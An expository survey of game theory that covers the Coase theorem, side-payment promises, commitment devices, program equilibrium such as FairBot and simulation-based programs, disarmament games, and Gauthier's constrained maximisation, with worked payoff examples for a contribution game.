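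To prove this in general, let *R*(*h*) and *F*(*h*) be what the rancher and the farmer get, in money, from a herd of size *h*. Suppose the farmer makes one offer, and the rancher would get *d* without a deal. The farmer has to leave the rancher with *d*, and so keeps *R*(*h*) + *F*(*h*) − *d*. Since *d* doesn't depend on the herd size they agree on, the farmer proposes the size that maximizes *R*(*h*) + *F*(*h*). A different law changes *d*, and therefore how they divide the total, but not the herd size that maximizes it.

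Each step of this argument relies on an assumption. The rights must be clear, or the two sides will disagree about *d*. They must know each other's payoffs, or the farmer may offer too little and get no deal. Bargaining must cost nothing, and a court must enforce the agreement. The payment itself must also not change how much either side values cattle or crops (no wealth effects).

The last assumption, that there are no wealth effects, matters less than the others. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020) reports dozens of inconsistent statements of the theorem and offers one that is valid: if people are rational and transacting is costless, they use resources efficiently whoever holds the rights at first. Wealth effects matter only for the claim that they reach the *same* efficient result. For example, a poor farmer may be unable to afford to buy quiet from a neighboring rancher, but would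 never sell the right to quiet if he already owned it. The size of the rancher's herd then depends on who holds the right at first.

Coase didn't think these conditions were common. According to Medema, he meant the bargaining result as a convenient fiction to show that Pigou's taxes are unnecessary in the frictionless world of economic theory. About two thirds of his article concerns the costs of coordinating in the real world. George Stigler turned the fiction into a named theorem in a 1966 textbook.

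The evidence on whether bargainers need clear property rights is mixed. In an experiment, Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that clear rights had only a limited effect on efficiency. They seem to matter more in real environmental disputes. Deryugina and colleagues found that many conflicts that looked suited to bargaining went to court instead, often because the parties disagreed about whether the polluter had a right to pollute. Where the parties did strike a bargain, both presumably gained, but an observer can't tell how close they came to the optimum.

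In the cattle example, only the rancher's choice affects the other party, so only the rancher has anything to sell. No list of assumptions includes this feature. In the contribution game, each player is both a buyer and a seller.

### Promises in the contribution game

If both players contribute, each gets 2. A player who switches to holding back gains 2 and costs the other player 3. It is therefore worth paying the other player anything from 2 to 3 to contribute, and 2 is the cheapest price that works. Suppose each player promises the other 2 for contributing. The payoffs, including the payments, become:

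| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 contributes** | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 holds back** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Contributing is now a best reply whatever the other player does. It gives the same payoff as holding back if the other contributes, and 1 more if the other doesn't. Promises of slightly more than 2 would break the tie. When both players contribute, they reach the joint optimum and the two payments cancel.

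So suitable promises exist, and Jackson and Wilkie use a two-stage game to determine whether self-interested players would make them. First, the players simultaneously announce promises, which can depend on all players' actions. Then they see all the promises and choose their actions. A promise can only commit the player who makes it to give money away. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole game.

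Suppose player 2 has promised to pay 2 for player 1's contribution. Player 1 can then promise player 2 a payment of 1.1 for every unit contributed, no matter who contributes it, instead of promising 2 for player 2's contribution.

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Player 1 holds back** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 now does better by holding back, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 knows this and contributes, because contributing yields 0.1 and holding back yields 0. Player 1 ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

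Player 1 promises to pay player 2 if player 1 contributes. This promise gives back 1.1 of the 2 that player 1 would have earned by contributing, and the remaining 0.9 is too little to make contributing worthwhile, so player 1 is credibly committed to not contributing. Player 2 can then no longer expect the (2, 2) outcome and will contribute for a payment barely above the 1 that a lone contributor loses. The efficient pair of promises is therefore not an equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie prove that every equilibrium of this two-stage game is inefficient, and that the players randomise over which promises to make.

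### What one player can secure by promising

Their general result for two players depends on the *solo payoff*, the most a player could secure if only that player could make promises. This assumes that if the promises leave several equilibria, the players end up in the one that is worst for the promiser. In the contribution game, a lone promiser can offer slightly more than 1 for the other's contribution, not contribute, and get almost 4 − 1 = 3. Each player's solo payoff is 3.

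Any outcome that the players reach without randomising over promises must give each of them at least their solo payoff. Otherwise, a player who was getting less could cancel the other player's promises by promising to return the same payments in the same circumstances, and secure the solo payoff by adding the promises that a lone promiser would make. In the contribution game, the two players would need 3 each, or 6 in total, but there are only 4 to share.

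This condition is necessary but not always sufficient, because some outcomes are equilibria only with promises, and those promises can create new opportunities for the other player. To get an exact condition, Jackson and Wilkie first find the smallest promises that make an outcome an equilibrium with the intended payoffs. They then check whether either player could do better by changing their own promises while the other's stayed the same. The outcome is *supportable* if and only if neither could.

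A slightly different dilemma passes this test. Suppose each player gets 3 if both contribute and 1 if neither does, while a lone contributor gets 0 and the free rider gets 4. Each player can promise to pay the other 1 after free-riding. Free-riding then brings only 3, the same as contributing. A player also gains nothing by paying the other to contribute and then holding back, because the payment must be just over 1, which leaves slightly less than 3. In the contribution game, the same strategy brings almost 3, compared with 2 from mutual contribution. Both games are prisoner's dilemmas with the same ranking of outcomes, so whether promises work depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order.

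The joint project, which pays 2 to each player if both contribute and nothing otherwise, does even better. Player 1 can promise to pay 1 if only player 2 contributes. Contributing is then best for player 2 whatever player 1 does, so player 1 contributes too and never pays. Each player can secure 2 this way. Promises can therefore solve a pure problem of trust by eliminating the bad equilibrium, where neither contributes, while the good one survives.

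Binding promises also lead to the joint optimum in Coase's own case, where only one party's action affects the other. Jackson and Wilkie confirm that it is an equilibrium for the victim to offer just enough to induce the efficient action.

Among competing firms, the result depends on whether they choose quantities or prices. Suppose two sellers choose quantities, the price is 1 minus the total quantity, and production costs nothing. Together they could earn 1/4 by acting as a monopoly. But one seller can commit to selling 3/5 and pay the other 0.04, the most it could earn by entering, to stay out. The first seller then earns 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.2. Either seller can do this, and the monopoly profit of 0.25 is too small to give both of them 0.2, so promises can't sustain the cartel. If the firms set prices instead, they can sustain the cartel by each promising to hand over half the monopoly profit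 if it undercuts the other. The cartel is the joint optimum only for the two firms, since their customers would prefer a price war.

Promises can also lead to an inefficient outcome in a game that already has an efficient equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a lopsided game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other.

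| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The joint optimum is for player 1 to swerve and player 2 to go straight, with a total payoff of 3, and it is an equilibrium. But player 1 can promise to pay 20 to player 2 if exactly that happens. If player 2 goes straight, player 1 would then get −19 by swerving, which is worse than the −10 from crashing. If player 2 swerves, player 1 was already better off going straight. Going straight is therefore player 1's dominant move, and player 2's best response is to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 without having to pay the 20, player 2 gets 0, and the total falls from 3 to 2.

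Player 2 can make the same promise with the roles reversed and also secure 2. By Jackson and Wilkie's condition, an outcome is supportable only if it gives the players a total of at least 4, and no outcome gives more than 3. If both players made such a promise at once, both would go straight and crash.

### Adding a third person

With three or more players, the cancelling trick becomes too expensive. Suppose the two players in the contribution game bring in a third person whose only role is to make or receive payments. Each original player promises to pay 12 to each of the other two people if the original players' choices differ. Both contributing and neither contributing are then equilibria. The original players agree to contribute, but to hold back if anyone announces different promises.

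If player 1 still tried to hold back and buy player 2's contribution, player 2 would owe 12 to player 1 and 12 to the third person, and would lose 1 by contributing alone. Player 1 would therefore have to offer more than 25 and would get back only 12. Without the third person, player 2 would owe 12 to player 1 alone, so player 1 could offer just over 13, get 12 back, and buy the contribution for little more than 1, as before.

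Jackson and Wilkie prove that with at least three players, every equilibrium of the original game survives when players can make promises. The players can also support any combination of actions that leaves everyone at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. The third player acts as an escrow agent, holding deposits and returning them to those who keep their word.

This makes the joint optimum possible but not inevitable, because the outcome in which nobody contributes remains possible too. The escrow agent also has to be honest. If the agent and player 1 acted together, they could refund what player 2 owed them, and the difficulties of the two-player game would return.

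### Small promises in many rounds

Geffner and colleagues look for a way to keep the benefits of promises without the third person. Their main example has a large gain that the players can't reach alone.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Player 2 is better off playing A whatever player 1 does, so both play A and get 0. If both played B, their payoffs would total 7. With a single round of promises, player 1 can make both playing B an equilibrium by offering player 2 only 1 to play B, since player 2 would then get −2 from either action when player 1 plays B. Player 1 has no reason to offer more, so player 2 would end up worse off than without promises.

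One remedy is a *rollback*. After the promises are made, each player votes on whether to keep them, and a single vote against cancels them all. Player 1 could promise to pay 6 to player 2 if both play B, which makes the payoffs 4 and 3. The players plan to keep the promises and play B if player 1 has promised exactly this, and otherwise to cancel all promises and play A. Neither player gains by departing from this plan, so it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same construction works in any finite game, but Geffner and colleagues consider it unrealistic to let each player cancel the other's binding promises.

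Their own scheme gets almost the same results with promises that nobody can annul. It has four steps.

1. Each player adds promises, to other players or to nobody, in which case the player destroys the money. For any one outcome, a player can add at most a small amount δ per round.
2. Everyone sees the new promises, and the payoffs change accordingly.
3. The players vote on whether to hold another round. They continue only if all agree.
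4. Once anyone votes to stop, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

In the example, suppose the cap is 1. In each of six rounds, Player 1 promises to pay Player 2 an additional 1 if both play B. This moves the payoffs from both playing B from (10, −3) to (4, 3) in steps of 1. The players then stop adding promises and play B. If anyone departs from this schedule, they stop at once and play A.

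Player 1 would prefer to stop after the first payment and collect 9. But player 2 responds to an early stop by playing A, and player 1's best reply is also A, for a payoff of 0. Player 1 can't avoid this punishment with a last-minute promise, because a player who abandons A while the other plays A loses 2, and no one can shift a payoff by more than 1 in a single round. Both playing A therefore remains an equilibrium, so player 1 has to keep paying until player 2 has the agreed 3.

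The cap works against the manoeuvre in the contribution game for the same reason. Suppose the cap is 1/4 per round. In each of eight rounds, both players promise to destroy another 1/4 if they hold back while the other contributes. After that, free-riding brings 4 − 2 = 2, no more than contributing does, so both contribute. A player who wanted to buy the other's contribution cheaply would need to promise more than 1, which takes at least five rounds. The other player would vote to stop after the first round, and both would hold back and get nothing.

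Geffner and colleagues prove that this works in any finite game with a *non-degenerate* equilibrium. For any division of the largest possible total that gives every player strictly more than that equilibrium does, there is a cap δ above zero for which the staged game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those payoffs. In the contribution game, this covers every division of 4 in which both shares are positive, which is the whole core except its two endpoints.

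Non-degeneracy has two parts. First, every action a player doesn't use in the equilibrium must be strictly worse for that player than those they do use. Second, if players randomise, the conditions that keep them indifferent must determine the probabilities, and a small change in payoffs must change those probabilities only slightly. Together, these guarantee that one round of capped promises can't destroy the punishment. Most equilibria satisfy both, but the following game has one that doesn't.

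| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays C** | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

Both playing A is an equilibrium that gives each player 5, while both playing C would give each 6. But each player is indifferent between A and B when the other plays A. In the first round, player 1 can promise to destroy δ if both play A, and to pay player 2 δ if player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B. However small δ is, this removes the equilibrium at A. Player 1 then votes to stop, and the only remaining equilibrium is for both to play B. Player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 2, instead of the 5 player 2 would get without promises. The total is 11, compared with 12 if both played C. If both playing A gave each player 5.5 instead, capping promises below 0.25 would protect that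 equilibrium.

Threats to destroy money are a weak point in some of these schemes. Jackson and Wilkie observe that once the game is over, the players may all want to renegotiate a costly punishment, but never a promise that only passes money between them. A player who must destroy 2, for example, could offer to share it with the wronged player instead. If both expect that, the threat deters less than it seems to.

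Geffner and colleagues also distinguish between what players can implement and what they will reach. Players might not discover such an intricate schedule on their own. The proofs spell it out, although the number of rounds grows as the cap shrinks and no simple formula gives a cap that is small enough. Players might also disagree about how to divide the gain, but they could adopt a default such as an equal split. Finally, the promising stage might create bad equilibria of its own, but these can't be much worse than the original ones because anyone can end the process after one small round.

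That last reply limits the damage but doesn't bring about the gain. Stopping at once and holding back is still an equilibrium of the contribution game with staged promises if everyone expects the others to do the same. Geffner and colleagues point to evidence that rational players tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their incentives are aligned. The stag hunt experiments are a reason for caution, since many subjects settled on hare even though both players would have preferred stag.

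### Fewer kinds of promise, better results

Before Jackson and Wilkie, economists had found that promises do lead to efficient contributions if players can only *match*, that is, pay in proportion to what others contribute. The idea goes back to Guttman in 1978, and employers and large donors often use such schemes. This finding is compatible with Jackson and Wilkie's because the manoeuvre that ruins the efficient promises requires player 1 to pay for player 1's own contribution, which a pure matching scheme forbids. Jackson and Wilkie point out that a donor who offers to match "any contributions", rather than only those made by other people, is no longer using a pure matching scheme.

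Goranko and Turrini (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations*, note that any promise that depends only on the recipient's action costs the promiser the same amount whatever the promiser does, so it can't change the promiser's own preferences between actions. Players restricted to such promises can still pay others to cooperate, but they can't use a promise to commit themselves to being uncooperative.

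Goranko and Turrini let players take turns making offers. In one version of their model, players are short-sighted and consider only the immediate effect of each offer. In the contribution game, such players could proceed like this, where each promise is to pay the other player for contributing.

| Latest promise | Who then contributes | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 promises 1.1 | Player 2 | 2.9, 0.1 |
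| Player 2 promises 2.1 | Player 1 | 1.1, 1.9 |
| Player 1 raises the promise to 2.1 | Both | 2, 2 |

Each promise benefits the player who makes it, and together the promises lead to the joint optimum. Player 1 starts with the same exploitative offer as before, but now can't refuse player 2's reply.

A one-sided promise doesn't secure cooperation in every dilemma. Suppose each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. The first player to make an offer would have to promise more than 3 to persuade the other to cooperate. That would leave the first player with less than 5 − 3 = 2, compared with 3 if no one makes an offer, so neither will go first. Goranko and Turrini solve this with paired offers. One player promises 3 for cooperation on condition that the other promises the same, and if the other refuses, both promises lapse.

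Even suitable promises may not guarantee cooperation if players don't trust each other to cooperate. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* reports an experiment in which subjects first chose how much to pay each other for cooperating and then played an asymmetric dilemma. In these games, any payments that could support mutual cooperation turned the dilemma into a coordination game in which mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

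Hal Varian's *compensation mechanism*, from *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed* (1994), restricts the players in another way, by controlling who sets which price. In the contribution game, each player announces a price for each player's contribution. Player 1 then receives the price player 2 announced for player 1's contribution, and pays the price player 2 announced for player 2's own contribution. Player 1's announced prices determine what player 2 receives and pays in the same way. Each player also pays a penalty if their price for their own contribution differs from the other player's price for it.

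Suppose both announce a price of 2.5 for each contribution. If both contribute, the payments cancel and each gets 2. A player who held back would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. Player 1 can't save money by announcing a lower price for player 2's contribution, because that lowers only what player 2 receives, while player 1's own payment depends on player 2's announcement. If the lower price led player 2 to hold back, player 1 would contribute alone and get −1 + 2.5 = 1.5, again less than 2. Any common price from 2 to 3 works the same way. Below 2, a player would rather hold back, and above 3, a player would rather be the only one to contribute and collect the payment.

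Under some technical conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the mechanism is efficient. This is stronger than the theorem about staged promises, which shows only that some equilibrium is efficient. But somebody has to run the mechanism, collect penalties, and cover any difference between what one player owes and the other is due. Unlike an authority that sets taxes, this operator doesn't need to know how much anyone benefits, but the players do, so they can't rely on the mechanism if they keep their valuations hidden.

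Players can also agree on a joint contract instead of making separate promises. In Li and Schweinzer's *Efficiency in strategic form games*, one player proposes a rule for sharing the total payoff from each outcome, and the rule takes effect only if everyone accepts it. In the contribution game, equal sharing is enough to make both players contribute. If only one contributes, each gets 1.5, so contributing raises a player's payoff from 0 to 1.5 if the other holds back, and from 1.5 to 2 if the other contributes. Both accept the rule because they would get 0 without it. More generally, Paltseva and Ellingsen find in *Confining the Coase Theorem* that when two players negotiate contracts about their behaviour, every equilibrium that meets the paper's consistency requirement is efficient. With more than two players, this result can fail if players are free to stay out of the negotiations.

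After signing such a contract, a player could still try to undo it with a further promise. Jackson and Wilkie suggest two defences. One is a clause that forbids any other contract between the parties. The other is to choose a contract that no later promise can profitably disturb, such as the equal split, which divides the total payoff equally in every outcome, so neither player can gain by steering the other away from the best one. The second defence requires less of the court, which only has to enforce the contract. Under an exclusivity clause, it must also refuse to enforce other voluntary promises.

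## What can players achieve by committing to conditional strategies?

The court in the last section enforced promises of money, but players could not bind themselves to an action. Suppose now that a player can commit to an action or to a rule that depends on the other player's rule, or that both players can sign a joint contract. In the contribution game, committing to an action achieves nothing, but a conditional rule or a joint contract is enough for both players to contribute.

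### Actions, rules and contracts

If player 1 irrevocably commits to contributing, player 2 holds back, so player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 4. If player 1 commits to holding back, player 2 holds back too and both get 0. Rong and Halpern (2018) make the same observation about the prisoner's dilemma in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, since the other player's best response to any action is to defect. Committing to an action is useful only if it changes what the other player wants to do, as in van Damme's example, where a player who could commit to A would get 2 instead of 1.

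Player 1 might instead commit to contributing if and only if player 2 does. This works if player 2 has to act first and player 1 can see what player 2 did, because player 2 then gets 2 by contributing and 0 by holding back. But when the players act at the same time, such rules may not determine the outcome, as Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) point out in *A commitment folk theorem*. If both players commit to matching each other, they could both contribute or both hold back. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both commitments. Similarly, if two shops each advertise a price 50 dollars below the other's, no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements.

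Kalai and colleagues avoid it by letting a rule depend on the other player's *rule*, not on the action that rule produces. Every pair of rules then leads to exactly one pair of actions. One such rule is "contribute if the other player has adopted this same rule, and otherwise hold back". If the players can choose this rule or either of the two plain actions, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Player 2: conditional rule | Player 2: contribute | Player 2: hold back |
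|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: conditional rule** | 2, 2 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: contribute** | −1, 4 | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Player 1: hold back** | 0, 0 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both players adopt the conditional rule, they are in equilibrium and reach the joint optimum. Both holding back is also an equilibrium. But the conditional rule never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the other player has adopted it. A player should therefore adopt it if there is even a small chance that the other has, so Selten's trembling-hand refinement eliminates the equilibrium in which both hold back, as it did in the joint project.

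Kalai and colleagues describe a divorce in which both spouses can hire lawyers who know each other's type. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer corresponds to the conditional rule in the table, and the spouses end up cooperating even though their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

A joint contract to contribute has the same effect. It comes into force only if both players sign it, so a player who signs alone loses nothing and can still choose not to contribute. If there are many possible contracts, the players have to pick the same one. Kalai and colleagues think this is likely if the players can talk first and hard to imagine if they can't.

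### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defines conditional rules precisely. Each player submits a computer program to act for them, and each program can read the other's text. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player would gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz took the idea from von Neumann, who explained that a program is both instructions and a file that other programs can read.

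The basic program compares the texts of the two submitted programs, contributes if they are identical, and holds back if they differ. When both players submit it, both get 2. If player 1 submits any other program, the texts differ, so player 2's program holds back and player 1 gets at most 0. The same is true for player 2, so neither player can gain by switching. According to Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998.

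Tennenholtz extends the idea to any finite game. The program contains a target strategy for every player and, for each possible deviator, the strategies with which the others can hold that player to their minimax payoff. Everyone plays the target if all the programs match, but if one player's program is different, the others punish that player. Programs can therefore support any payoffs that the players can produce by randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff.

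This resembles the folk theorems for repeated games, but the players meet only once and need no patience. For example, player 2 can always contribute while player 1 contributes half the time, so that player 1 gets 3 on average and player 2 gets 0.5. In the repeated contribution game, player 2 would accept that division only with a discount factor of at least 0.8. In the one-shot game with programs, player 2 accepts it because switching to any other program would give player 2 at most 0.

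The programs choose only actions, so they can't transfer money between players. In the contribution game, the most player 1 can get while player 2 gets at least 0 is 10/3, which happens when player 2 always contributes and player 1 contributes a third of the time. The division (4, 0) is in the core, but the players can't achieve it unless they can also make payments. Without payments, they can achieve the joint optimum only with an equal split.

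### Programs that are written differently

If one player adds a stray space to the basic program, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Two communities that each wrote their own version would never cooperate with each other, even though all their members wanted to. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare the result to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could carry a list of other acceptable texts, but someone would have to find and approve each one in advance.

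Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will contribute when it faces FairBot. FairBot contributes if it finds a proof and holds back otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot by holding back while FairBot contributes.

Two FairBots contribute when they meet, though this is less obvious because each contributes only if it can first prove that the other will. The result follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let *P* be the statement that both programs contribute. If *P* had a proof, each FairBot would find that the other contributes and so would contribute itself, which would make *P* true. The proof system can establish this from the texts of the programs, so it can prove the statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". Löb's theorem says that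 a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. A proof of *P* therefore exists, and both programs find it and contribute.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different proof systems. A real program can't search for proofs forever, but a version that checks only proofs up to a certain length also works if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalises this bounded theory in Lean, a system in which a computer checks each proof.

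FairBot contributes when it meets a program that always contributes, and so gets 2 when it could have got 4 by holding back. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which also requires proof, before it contributes, that the other program would hold back against one that always holds back. PrudentBot holds back against unconditional contributors but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

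Proofs about programs are often hard to find. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes.

The program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) breaks this circle by contributing unconditionally with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that choice. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that contributes unconditionally. Each program up the chain copies that choice, so both contribute. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, except that the program copies the other's simulated choice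 instead of its choice in the previous round.

The probability ε has to be small enough that a rival can't gain by exploiting the program. Suppose a rival program holds back with a small probability *d* in the contribution game. Holding back gains it 2, or 2*d* on average. But with probability (1 − ε)*d*, it holds back in the simulation, and the other program then holds back too. The rival loses 3 when this happens, or 3(1 − ε)*d* on average. It therefore gains nothing overall if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, which means ε can be at most 1/3. Below that limit, the rival can't gain by holding back more often either.

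Two players can cooperate even if they choose different methods. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot, and also with PrudentBot if PrudentBot tolerates a little unconditional cooperation. The program that compares texts cooperates with none of these three. So the objection about stray spaces is serious for Tennenholtz's original program but not for program equilibrium in general, at least when two players face a dilemma of this kind.

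With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which may simulate two more, so the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation they run. These programs can support any payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff, including those that require a joint lottery.

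Without shared random numbers, the programs may fail to coordinate a punishment. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. The first pirate can run off with 14, but if both of the others hire a lawyer, everybody gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program runs off with probability 3/4, and does so either in every simulated round or in none. The other two programs can each detect the plan at most 3/4 of the time, independently of each other, so often only one hires a lawyer. The first pirate gets 10.75 on average. If the others punish by running off too, the first pirate still gets more than 10, so programs of this type can't sustain full cooperation here.

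### Lotteries and mediators

Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs that players can produce by randomising independently, which is sometimes a severe limit. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if both relinquish, neither gets anything. Each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium gives them 2 each. They could average 5 each by tossing a coin to decide who fights. If they randomise independently, they sometimes both fight or both relinquish, so the most that both can average is 3.125.

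To allow joint lotteries, Kalai and colleagues have each player submit a description of a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions match, the device adds the numbers, drops the whole part and uses the remaining fraction to draw the outcome. For the coin toss, player 1 fights if the fraction is below 1/2, and player 2 fights otherwise. If the descriptions differ, both players take their fallback actions.

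Neither player can rig this lottery. If player 2 picks a number uniformly at random, the fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever number player 1 picks. If one player describes a different lottery, the other plays a fallback action, which in equilibrium holds the deviator to their minimax payoff. In this game the fallback action is to fight, and the deviator gets at most 2.

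The *commitment folk theorem* generalises the example. For any finite two-player game, there is a single set of devices that can support in equilibrium every pair of average payoffs that a lottery over outcomes can produce, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. The devices are voluntary, because a player can always choose an action without one, and no device can respond to which action that player chose. The result extends to more players if those who punish can coordinate.

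Players who can make conditional commitments in a single game can achieve everything that perfectly patient players can achieve by playing the same game forever. They also face the same problem of many equilibria, including bad ones. Kalai and colleagues add that their commitment devices are mathematical constructs and may not be natural in practice.

Players can also commit through a mediator, which is a more familiar arrangement. In the model of Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006), a mediator asks the players for the right to act on their behalf and follows a procedure that they know in advance. Any player can refuse and play directly. In the contribution game, the mediator could contribute for both players if both authorise it, and contribute nothing if only one does. The payoffs are then the same as in the table above, with authorising the mediator in place of the conditional rule. This arrangement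 requires the players to trust the mediator instead of reading each other's programs.

A mediator can also respond to several players who deviate together, whereas Tennenholtz's program is designed to punish one deviator at a time. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that in a broad class of settings, mediators can make desirable outcomes stable even against group deviations. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz find that what a mediator can achieve depends on the information it has. They also identify a natural class of mediators that can implement fair and efficient outcomes from which no group will want to deviate.

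### Giving up options

Players can also commit by making some of their own strategies unavailable. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) studies players who take turns doing this before the game begins. A player who gives up too much at once risks being exploited. In the contribution game, a player who gives up the option of holding back has committed to contributing, so the other player will take the payoff of 4 without giving up any strategies.

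Smaller steps are safer. A player can give up some ways of randomising, for example by ruling out any strategy that contributes with a probability below 0.2. Suppose the players take turns to cut their own maximum chance of holding back by a fifth, and both stop for good if either misses a turn. After player 1's first step, player 1 has to contribute at least a fifth of the time. If player 2 stops there, player 2 gets only 0.8 on average. If they continue, both come ever closer to contributing for certain, and to payoffs of 2 each. At every later step, too, stopping would give a player less than 2. (There must be no known last step, or the plan would unravel like a repeated game with a known last round.)

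Deng and Conitzer prove a folk theorem for this kind of disarmament. If players can rule out mixed strategies, they can obtain all desirable payoffs, and an efficient algorithm finds a way to do this approximately. The capped promises of payment in the last section rely on the same idea. If players can rule out only whole actions, even deciding whether they can reach a given outcome is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. *Disarmament Games with Resource* makes the model more realistic by having players destroy resources, which eliminates every strategy that needs them, and proves a similar folk theorem for when players can give up a fraction of a resource.

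It is hard for others to check that a player contributed with probability 0.2, since they see only what the player did. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify afterwards. The simplest is a promise not to take a particular action, and two players can make such promises conditional on each other. In the contribution game, each could announce that they won't hold back if the other makes the corresponding commitment. This solves the problem in one step, whereas unconditional disarmament needed many. An enforcer has to check only the announcements and the actions.

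### Can a disposition replace a device?

All these schemes need something that holds players to their rules, such as a computer that runs the submitted program. Some philosophers and game theorists have argued that rational people can cooperate without it. Anatol Rapoport suggested in the 1960s that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, knowing that the other will too. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". It is controversial because neither player's choice affects the other's. In a program equilibrium, by contrast, submitting a different program changes what the other player's program does.

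The philosopher David Gauthier looked for such a link in people's characters. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he distinguishes *straightforward maximisers*, who always take the action that pays them most, from *constrained maximisers*, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return. He argues that a rational person who could choose between the two dispositions would choose the constrained one, because others can partly recognise a person's disposition and will cooperate only with constrained maximisers. He also argues that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when refusing to cooperate would pay more at that moment.

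The argument depends on how well people recognise each other. Gauthier assumes that they are "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both hold back. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, the constrained maximiser is fooled and contributes alone with probability *q*. With the payoffs of the contribution game, the two dispositions earn on average:

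- constrained: 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- straightforward: 4*rq*

Constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers if *p*/*q* is greater than 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*), where *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers succeed in cooperating when they meet, *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser is fooled when meeting a straightforward one, and *r* is the constrained share of the population. The ratio must be above 2.5 if half the population is constrained, and above 6.5 if only a tenth is. Even if almost everyone is constrained, it must be above 2. So a person's disposition has to be fairly easy to read, and the first few constrained maximisers in a selfish population need to be much better judges of character than those who come later.

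Duclaux and colleagues find a similar dependence among programs that have only partial information about each other. Their setting is equivalent to the original game if a program's information never depends on which program it is facing, and to Tennenholtz's if the information is exact. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged under *replicator dynamics*, in which programs that earn more than average become more common.

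The economist Ken Binmore objects in *Playing Fair* (1994) that Gauthier has changed the game. A player who chooses an observable, binding disposition is making a move in a larger game whose strategies are dispositions. Cooperation can be an equilibrium of that game, but it remains irrational in the prisoner's dilemma itself, where players choose only actions. Barasz and colleagues point out that in the 1980s Binmore was already considering games between machines that could read each other's descriptions, and that he rejected cooperation in the dilemma as irrational then too.

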